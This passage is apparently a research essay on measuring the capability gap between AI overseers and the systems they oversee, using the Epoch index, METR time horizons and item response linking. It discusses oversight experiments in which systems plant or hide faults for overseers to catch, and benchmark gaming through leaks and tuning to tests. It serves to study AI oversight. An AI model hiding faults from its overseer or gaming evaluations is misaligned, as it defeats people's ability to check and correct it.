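Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. This treats the index as an interval scale, which a slope ratio also requires because it compares the sizes of gaps at different levels.

Like any item response model, the index is open to the objection that its even spacing comes from the choice of curve, and that an uneven scale can fit the scores equally well. On a scale where capability doubles with every 10 index points, the rise from 140 to 150 is twice as large as the rise from 130 to 140. Steady progress of 15 index points a year would then count as progress that becomes 2.8 times as fast each year, which would pass Anthropic's doubling test with no change in any model.

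There is also no obvious reason why science questions, programming tasks and video comprehension should all follow the same curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about as well as their logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. But the two shapes imply different capability gaps between the same scores. Going from 85% to 95% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but three times as much on the logistic curve.

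The best reply is that capability has no single true spacing, but the index's spacing is still useful. If the logistic curve is right, a gain of ten index points multiplies the odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 8, whatever the starting level. Elo points have the same kind of meaning. When the index began, about 5 points also corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The choice of curve matters less where several benchmarks of suitable difficulty overlap, because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle.

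That reply is good enough for comparing gaps at nearby levels. Even on the scale that doubles every 10 points, the gap from 158 to 161 is only 23% larger than the gap from 155 to 158. The reply is much weaker for gaps that are far apart on the scale, or at the frontier, where few benchmarks are hard enough. Researchers could test this directly for oversight by checking whether an overseer 10 points behind catches as many faults when the system is at 160 as when it is at 140.

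## METR's time horizon: human working time as the yardstick

The Epoch index takes its origin and unit from two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whereas METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, bases its measure on human working time. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, then works out a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model fails on half its attempts. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes, while METR put that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

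Human working time is an attractive unit because an hour is the same length every year. But someone has to measure how many hours each task takes, and the tasks with good measurements have been getting too easy for the strongest models.

### From timed people to a time horizon

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR hires to do them have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the human time is 2 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR had no valid times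 for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

Each model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits this curve to the model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. A model with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour one.

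METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen variants of one task therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon may be the better measure for overseers, because an overseer that misses half of what it should catch is of little use.

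A model's chance of success varies between tasks, even when they are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Two models with the same horizon could therefore fail on different tasks, and an overseer may be unable to do the task it has to check.

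### Why the anchor lies outside the pool

METR's curve is an item response model in which an AI model's ability is ln h and a task's difficulty is ln t. METR derives each task's difficulty from human working time before any AI model attempts it, whereas the Epoch index has to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

This fixes both the origin and the unit. Replacing every ability θ with Aθ + B would require changing the difficulties too, and they would then no longer match the recorded human times. METR also fits each model separately, so adding new models wouldn't change GPT-4's horizon, though changing the tasks or the human times could.

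However, the slope is hard to estimate when each model is fitted separately. METR found that a version with one slope for all models predicted unseen results better. In that version, adding a model can slightly change the shared slope and therefore every model's horizon. The human times would still fix the scale, but a model's horizon would no longer be strictly independent of the other models.

A capability gap on this scale is most naturally a number of doublings:

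gap = log₂(system's horizon / overseer's horizon)

An overseer with a time horizon of 1 hour and a system with a time horizon of 8 hours are three doublings apart. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as they should have, the true horizons are 30 minutes and 4 hours, which are still three doublings apart. Multiplying every human time by the same factor shifts both horizons equally on a logarithmic scale, so the gap stays the same. If the factor grows with task length, it changes the unit of the scale and the error doesn't cancel.

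### From the first suite to the November 2026 update

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and reported that they were doubling about every seven months. Most of the tasks used in this calculation took people 8 hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026).

Version 1.1, from January 2026, removed some flawed tasks and added longer ones. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new version, puts recent growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024. At these rates, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 and 7.6 months, respectively.

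A month later, Opus 4.6 had almost exhausted the new suite. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the resulting 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

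The interval is so wide because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that come close. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success curve falls to 50%, and a model that succeeds on most of the longest tasks gives little information about where that happens. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At the time, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models with no horizon.

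METR extended the range in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results and a new capability index called MCI. METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

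Human working time links one task suite to the next on the time-horizon scale. A 40-hour task is 2.3 doublings above an 8-hour one, even if no model has attempted both. School tests need anchor questions to make this link, and the Epoch index needs shared models. METR also recalculated older models' horizons on version 1.1, so models such as GPT-4 have a value from each of the first two suites. Comparing these values helps check the link.

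The link depends on accurate human times for the longest tasks, which are the hardest to measure. Suppose METR's estimates for the new long tasks are twice the true values, while its times for the older tasks are correct. A weak overseer's horizon would hardly change, because it depends on the shorter tasks. The newest system's horizon could be up to twice its true length, which would make the measured capability gap up to one doubling too wide. Testing more models and running them more times wouldn't reveal the error.

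A capability index that uses only models' results avoids this problem, since nobody has to time the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that because the Epoch index isn't tied to an outside measure, it can combine many benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

### How much one estimate depends on the analysis

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time horizon calculations. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, a form of regularization that made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong model that passes most tasks, and at a shorter one for a weak model that fails most of them. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. If the overseen system's horizon fell by 20% and its older overseer's stayed the same, the gap between them shrank by about a third of a doubling.

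In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) went on to test how other choices affect the estimates. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive, because it was closest to the end of the suite:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
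| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie inside the 95% interval, the last one only just.

The strangest result is that counting the short tasks as solved lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a quarter, even though it improves the model's results. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. A steep logistic curve makes such failures extremely unlikely, so a handful of them flattens the whole fitted curve and moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Counting the short tasks as solved makes the curve steeper, which also almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

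Leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. Almost all of the drop comes from a few public tasks that reward optimization, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. On one of them it succeeded every time, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Leaked answers could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

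Those few tasks affect the gap between two models even more. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, so Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings ahead on the full suite. Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at about 5 hours on the private tasks, Opus 4.6 would be only half a doubling ahead.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest. To correct for this, METR added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR couldn't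 rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

Simply combining two of METR's intervals would also give the wrong interval for the gap, because METR repeatedly resamples the tasks for each model separately. The overseer and the system took the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy for their length, both horizons rise and part of the error cancels. Drawing one sample of tasks for both models each time, and calculating the gap from it, would give the right interval. It would probably be narrower where both models are well inside the range of the suite, but it would still be very wide for a system near the top.

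### Equal ratios and equal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Over most of the range, difficulty rises by nearly the same amount with each doubling, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

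Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters when the overseer is an old model. GPT-4 and several of its contemporaries have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and in that range a gap of two doublings may represent very little difference in capability.

The new curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. For some models in the flat region, it gave horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals. But their statistical model also estimates each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it to human time. When they rescaled these abilities to METR's chart, they matched it almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

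So METR's published horizons may measure ability better than they measure human time. METR's straight line depends on a model's results across the whole suite, and one flat stretch changes it little. Equal ratios on METR's chart then correspond roughly to equal steps of ability in Nguyen and Fithian's model, which makes the chart useful for comparing gaps, although which steps count as equal depends on the chosen formula, as in any item response model. But a published figure of 10 minutes may not be the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and Nguyen and Fithian think such a number shouldn't be called a time horizon.

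The relationship may also not stay straight beyond 30 hours, and Cotra gives a reason to expect that it won't. One person has to do a one-hour bug fix alone, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long software project into parts. If an AI can do each part and keep good records, it may be able to do the whole project. Going from 100 hours to 1,000 might then take much less extra capability than going from 1 hour to 10. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, but this would change the unit partway up the scale.

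### Trends hold better than levels

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times in METR's data. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact and ignores failed attempts. Carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

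The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A trend depends on the ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies all of them by 2.3 doesn't affect the trend. The capability gap between an overseer and a system also depends on a ratio, so even if allowing for failed attempts raised the overseer's horizon by 28% and the system's by 47%, the gap would grow by only 0.2 doublings.

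ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time, but can't test this without more data from METR. Suppose the recorded time for 1-hour tasks is right, but the people who did the 16-hour tasks were unusually good and finished in 8 hours. Models with true horizons of 1 hour and 16 hours are four doublings apart, but the chart would show three. If the new suite relies even more on exceptional experts for its longest tasks, the scale will be compressed most at the top, where the newest systems are.

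### When the overseer is a person

The time horizon is appealing for human oversight because every task with a human time already provides a comparison with people. The Swedish chess testers, by contrast, had to arrange special games to connect their list to human play.

A human overseer is harder to place on the scale. A skilled person given enough time can finish many long tasks, so they have no fixed horizon like a model's. The natural substitute is the time they have for the job. If a system has a horizon of 12 hours and a reviewer has 90 minutes to check its work, the gap is log₂(12/1.5), or three doublings. The reviewer would need eight times the available time to do a task at the system's horizon from scratch.

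Checking work may be much quicker than doing it, though, and METR's times don't show how much quicker. A reviewer might verify a program in minutes by running a good set of tests, or might take longer to find one deliberately hidden fault than the author took to write the program. To use the scale for human oversight, researchers would have to time people checking work with known faults and see how checking time grows with the length of the original task.

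Errors in the overall level of the human times also matter more here. A constant factor in those times cancels when two models are compared, but in this comparison only the system's side comes from METR's measurements. METR says its times are probably too long for professionals doing similar work in their own jobs, because the people it hires have little background knowledge of each task. Its 2-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours. If a reviewer who knows the code would need only a third of the recorded time, the system's 12-hour horizon amounts to 4 hours of that reviewer's work, and the gap is 1.4 doublings instead of three.

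### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten standards. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam tried to estimate the size of the difference by comparing horizons extrapolated to METR's scale with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from the Epoch index gave frontier models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times the one from Google's, which implies horizons on real work of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matched the models on both sides, the ratios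 fell to 33 and 41.

These ratios combine the messiness of real work with any error in the extrapolation, so they don't measure a fault in METR's own results. Still, even the smaller ratios are five doublings or more. If messy work shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, that factor would cancel out of the gap between two models, but not the gap between a model and a human overseer. We also have little reason to expect the factor to be the same for every model.

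*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a cruder test, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two ranked highest on the Epoch index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These weaknesses are a particular problem for AI overseers, because deciding whether work is sound often takes the same kind of judgement. A model may therefore be a much weaker supervisor than one would expect from a coding horizon of many hours.

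### People who now work with AI

Human working time is a consistent measure only if the people being timed stay comparable, and professionals increasingly work with AI. Suppose METR found that a task took people 8 hours working alone, then later found that it took people using AI 4 hours. If a model's horizon was exactly at that task, its measured horizon would fall from 8 hours to 4 even though its abilities hadn't changed. If only the newer tasks had the shorter times, the top of the scale would also be compressed.

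METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured how much a better assistant speeds people up. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had 8 hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in 8 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

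On this task, an hour of work with Fable 5 was therefore equivalent to 1.8 hours with Opus 4.6, a difference of 0.85 doublings. If horizons grow tenfold a year, that difference equals about three months of AI progress. Changing the assistant between two rounds of timing could thus shift the scale considerably.

The pilot used one task, and METR presents it as preliminary. AI does best on clean, measurable tasks like optimizing a script, so the figure could be quite different for reviewing code or judging an argument. Active human time excludes time the AI spends working alone, which matters if the overseer has a deadline.

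The design is promising because the task stays the same while the assistant changes. If METR repeats it with a later model, it can compare the new results directly with the old ones, at least until the script is so fast that there is little left to gain. A version in which people look for faults in a fixed set of programs would show how much better assisted overseers are getting. For the time horizon, METR can keep timing people who work without AI, though working that way will become less and less like their normal jobs. Or it can give everyone the same frozen assistant, and keep that model running for as long as the scale is in use.

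## A worked calculation of the gap over three model generations

Suppose a research group measures the capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees over three model generations, using a harder test each time. The gap is 1.0 on the first test, 1.2 on the second and 1.5 on the third, so it seems to have grown by half. The example is invented, but a real group could follow every step of the calculation.

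### Three tests and four models

The models are called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, from oldest to newest. Ash oversees Birch in the first generation, Birch oversees Cedar in the second, and Cedar oversees Elm in the third. Whenever the group brings in a new test, it also gives it to the previous generation's pair, whose weights haven't changed. The models' positions on the three tests are:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
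|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.00 | −0.90 | not taken |
| Birch | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| Cedar | not taken | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Elm | not taken | not taken | 2.00 |

Ash and Birch are 1.0 apart on test 1 and 1.2 apart on test 2. Neither model has changed, so a unit on test 2 stands for less capability than a unit on test 1, and the group has to multiply any gap on test 2 by 1.0/1.2 = 0.833. Birch and Cedar are 1.20 apart on test 2 and 1.33 apart on test 3, which gives a conversion of 0.9 from test 3 to test 2. (Two models are the bare minimum for a link and leave no way to check it. A real group would use many more, or link the tests through anchor questions as schools do.)

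On the scale of test 1, the later gaps are

Generation 2: 1.2 × 0.833 = 1.0

Generation 3: 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.833 = 1.125

The gap therefore stayed the same and then grew by an eighth. Three quarters of the apparent widening came from the change of unit.

### How linking errors add up

The conversions are estimates. If each has a standard error of 5% and the errors are independent, two of them together have a standard error of

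√(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071

or about 7%. The third gap is then 1.125 ± 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.28. That interval includes 1.0, so the group can't rule out that the gap is as wide as it was at the start.

The evidence that the gap grew is stronger between the second and third generations than between the first and third, because comparing the second and third needs only one conversion. On the scale of test 2, the gap grew from 1.2 to 1.35, an increase of 12.5%, or 2.2 standard errors. The estimated growth between the first and third generations is also 12.5%, but that is only 1.6 standard errors.

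Neither figure includes uncertainty in the models' positions. If each position also has a standard error of 0.05, the growth since the first generation is barely one standard error, and the group shouldn't report it as a finding.

Independent errors of 5% per link add up to 10% after four links and 16% after ten. Errors in the same direction add up much faster. If developers always tune their newest models to the newest test, and this makes every conversion 5% too high, the estimated gap will be 63% too wide after ten links.

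The group can check the chain by giving Ash test 3. The two conversions multiply to 0.75, so Ash and Birch should be 1.0/0.75 = 1.33 apart on that test. If they are 1.6 apart, at least one of the conversions is wrong.

If Ash takes test 3, the group could skip the conversions and compare all three gaps on that one test. But Ash would be at about −2.17 on it. On questions with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, Ash would get only 4% right, so its position would be very uncertain.

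### The same test on the same day

If the group took Cedar's position from test 2 and Elm's from test 3, it would calculate a gap of 2.00 − 1.50 = 0.5, even though the two models are 1.5 apart on test 3. Few people would mix tests with different names, but it is much easier to do this with two versions of a test that share a name.

OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra within three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). An archived copy from 2:23 p.m. listed Astra's rate as 4.2%, and a copy from 5:20 p.m. listed it as 2%. The listed rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI kept changing the figures afterwards and described the changes as fixes that would let users make meaningful comparisons.

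Because both rates changed, the gap between the models shrank only slightly in percentage points, from 8.0 to 7.4. Comparing Astra's new rate with a saved copy of Sol's old one would have given 10.2. In log-odds, though, the gap grew from 1.15 to 1.63, because Astra's drop from 4.2% to 2% is large on that scale, which magnifies changes near zero. Even when a developer revises both models' rates together, the gaps before and after the revision may not be in the same unit.

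For the same reason, the group should rerun the frozen models each time instead of copying their old scores. It also needs to know that they are still frozen, which is hard to confirm if a developer runs the model and customers can only send it questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fits item response models to 192 language models' answers on eight safety benchmarks, and reports that the method can detect when the model behind such a service has changed.

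Reruns needn't use many questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several of the benchmarks. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) needed only 50 questions per benchmark from a pool of 37,682, by choosing the most informative next question for each model. But when questions are chosen separately for each model, the overseer and the system take different tests, and the gap between them depends more heavily on the formula. It would be safer to measure the gap by choosing one short set of questions and giving it to both.

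### Questions that neither model finds trivial or impossible

In the two-parameter item response model, the information that a question gives about a model's position is

a²P(1 − P)

where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of getting it right. This is largest at P = 50% and almost zero near 0% or 100%. The standard error of a position is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

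If 100 questions with a discrimination of 1 are all midway between Cedar and Elm, Cedar gets 32% right and Elm gets 68%, and the gap of 1.5 has a standard error of 0.30. If the questions are all 4 units easier, the scores are 96% and 99% and the standard error is 1.21, nearly as large as the gap. The group would need about sixteen times as many of these easy questions to bring the standard error back to 0.30. Questions 4 units harder than the midpoint also give a standard error of 1.21.

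Even with ideal questions, reducing the standard error of each position to 0.05, as in the earlier calculation, takes about 1,800 questions at the midpoint.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how uncertain an estimate becomes when the benchmarks have too few hard questions. The time horizon is the length of task the model can do without first reasoning in writing. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Its estimated time horizon was 7.2 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 minutes to no upper limit. Adding hypothetical benchmarks to the calculation lowered the estimate to 28 minutes in one scenario. The two estimates differ by almost four doublings, so the gap between Astra and any fixed overseer would be uncertain by at least that much.

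A benchmark that is mostly too easy may still contain usable anchor questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks no longer provided information about new models, but that a set of harder tasks still distinguished between those models. The group measuring the gap could keep the harder tasks from an old test and drop the rest, as long as its older overseer sometimes gets them right.

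### Questions that favour one family of models

A test has measurement invariance if two models of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever family they come from. Without it, part of the gap reflects the choice of questions.

Suppose Cedar and Elm come from different developers, and a quarter of the questions on test 3 are 0.8 units easier for Elm's family than for Cedar's. If all the questions are about equally informative, Elm's position rises by roughly 0.2 and the gap grows from 1.5 to 1.7. On the scale of test 1, the gap is then 1.275, and its growth since the first generation is 27.5% instead of 12.5%.

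*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects of this kind among more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. About 9% of the variation in scores was associated with who contributed the model, more than with its architecture or the way it was set up for use. Contributors also differ in training and documentation, so the figure doesn't prove that any question is unfair. The same kind of training after the main run can raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another, which is a more direct warning. If Elm's developer changed that training between generations, the gap could widen on one test and narrow on another with no general change in capability.

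Hardy and colleagues also found that results on some questions were more correlated than the models' abilities could explain. Near-duplicate questions make a test less precise than its length suggests. If questions come in groups of five, and the leftover correlation within each group is 0.3, the standard error is about 1.5 times what the usual formula gives. The 5% error per link becomes 7.4%, and two links together add 10.5% instead of 7%.

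The group can test for invariance by taking many models from each family, matching them by ability, and comparing their success on each question. But it shouldn't automatically drop every question that favours Elm's family. If those questions are about code, and Elm will be writing code, the advantage is real and Cedar has to cope with it. Reporting a separate gap for code makes more sense. If dropping a few questions turns a growing gap into a shrinking one, the general figure is useless.

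### Leaked questions

Leaked test questions cause the same kind of uneven error, and the newest model is the most likely to benefit. Suppose every question on test 3 has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, so that Elm gets 73.1% right. If a fifth of the questions were in Elm's training data and it now always answers them correctly, its score rises to 78.5% and its position from 2.00 to 2.29. After conversion the gap is 1.35, so it appears to have grown by 35% instead of 12.5%.

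Checks for leaks can also be wrong. In the forum discussion *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one check indicated that a model had memorized a paper that came out after the model did. A commenter suggested a better method: give the model only the title and author list, ask it to recall as much of the paper as possible, and compare its answer with the guesses of a model from before the paper appeared. A frozen overseer can also provide this comparison. If Cedar's training ended before test 3 came out, its guesses show how much of the test a model can reconstruct without having seen it.

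Keeping the questions private is more reliable than trying to detect leaks afterwards. The group could also calculate the gap twice, once from questions that were public before Elm's training ended and once from new ones of similar difficulty. If the gap is clearly wider on the old questions, the group should discard the figure calculated from them.

### The test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player has to work out the rules. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

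The gap between two models can change direction depending on the setup each one uses. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. If Fable 5.2 were overseeing GPT-6.2 Astra, the overseer would be 8.7 points ahead with both on the standard setup, but 21 points behind if Astra used its adapted setup and Fable 5.2 stayed on the standard one.

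The apparent progress also depends on the setup. R&D World reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, the score rose by 7.6 points on the standard setup and 0.1 with the adapter. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

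Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why more questions don't solve the problem. They write a model's score as its true level plus separate terms for the phrasing of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context, with random noise on top. Only the noise averages out. If c is the total effect of the setup on a model, the measured gap is

(S − O) + (c for the system − c for the overseer)

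The setup's effect cancels out of the gap only if it changes both models' scores by the same amount, and identical prompts don't guarantee that. A prompt that raises Elm's score by 0.3 and Cedar's by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the gap.

The best setup depends on the purpose of the measurement. A standard setup is best for following models over time, because a special adapter for each new system would mix progress in models with progress in adapters. Safety depends on how the two models perform in the setups they will actually use. If Elm will keep its reasoning between calls in deployment, a test that deletes that reasoning understates the gap. The group should measure both ways and keep each method fixed across generations.

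### Whether the gap still predicts oversight

A gap can pass all these checks and still be irrelevant to oversight. In the example, the gap between Ash and Birch and the gap between Birch and Cedar are both 1.0. If the general gap is enough to predict oversight, Ash should catch Birch's faults about as often as Birch catches Cedar's.

Suppose the group asks each system to plant 100 faults, and the overseers catch 70 in the first generation and 55 in the second. The difference of 15 points is 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Planting faults may have become easier relative to finding them as both models improved, as happened in the code game that Engels and colleagues studied. Whatever the cause, the group can no longer use a gap of 1.0 to predict a catch rate of 70%.

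Some oversight depends on judgements that have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

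Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. The other models' agreement rates were within the range expected from guessing.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard error of 5.2 points, so if all nineteen models had guessed independently, we would expect the best to score nearly 60%. Two results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

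Those figures imply that Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the more direct one despite instructions not to. This tendency is a failure of measurement invariance between people and models, and a model that overcame it could improve quickly.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Readers of the forum version of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed the proposals with one another and the models hadn't. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A team member accepted in a reply that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so more careful reviews might set a higher human standard.

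The models' scores also depended on what the prompt included. With the scoring guide alone, Opus 5 got 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48%. When the prompt also contained examples of the researchers' judgements, Opus 5 fell to 41% and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 54%. Some of this variation is noise because the test is so small, and it would be unwise to rank overseers by their scores on it.

Choosing between proposals is only one part of oversight, and a model that does it badly may still be excellent at finding faults in code. But a group that wants Cedar to judge Elm's research plans can't assume a general gap of 1.125 applies to that job. It would have to collect researchers' judgements on a few hundred plans and see how often Cedar agrees with the researchers.
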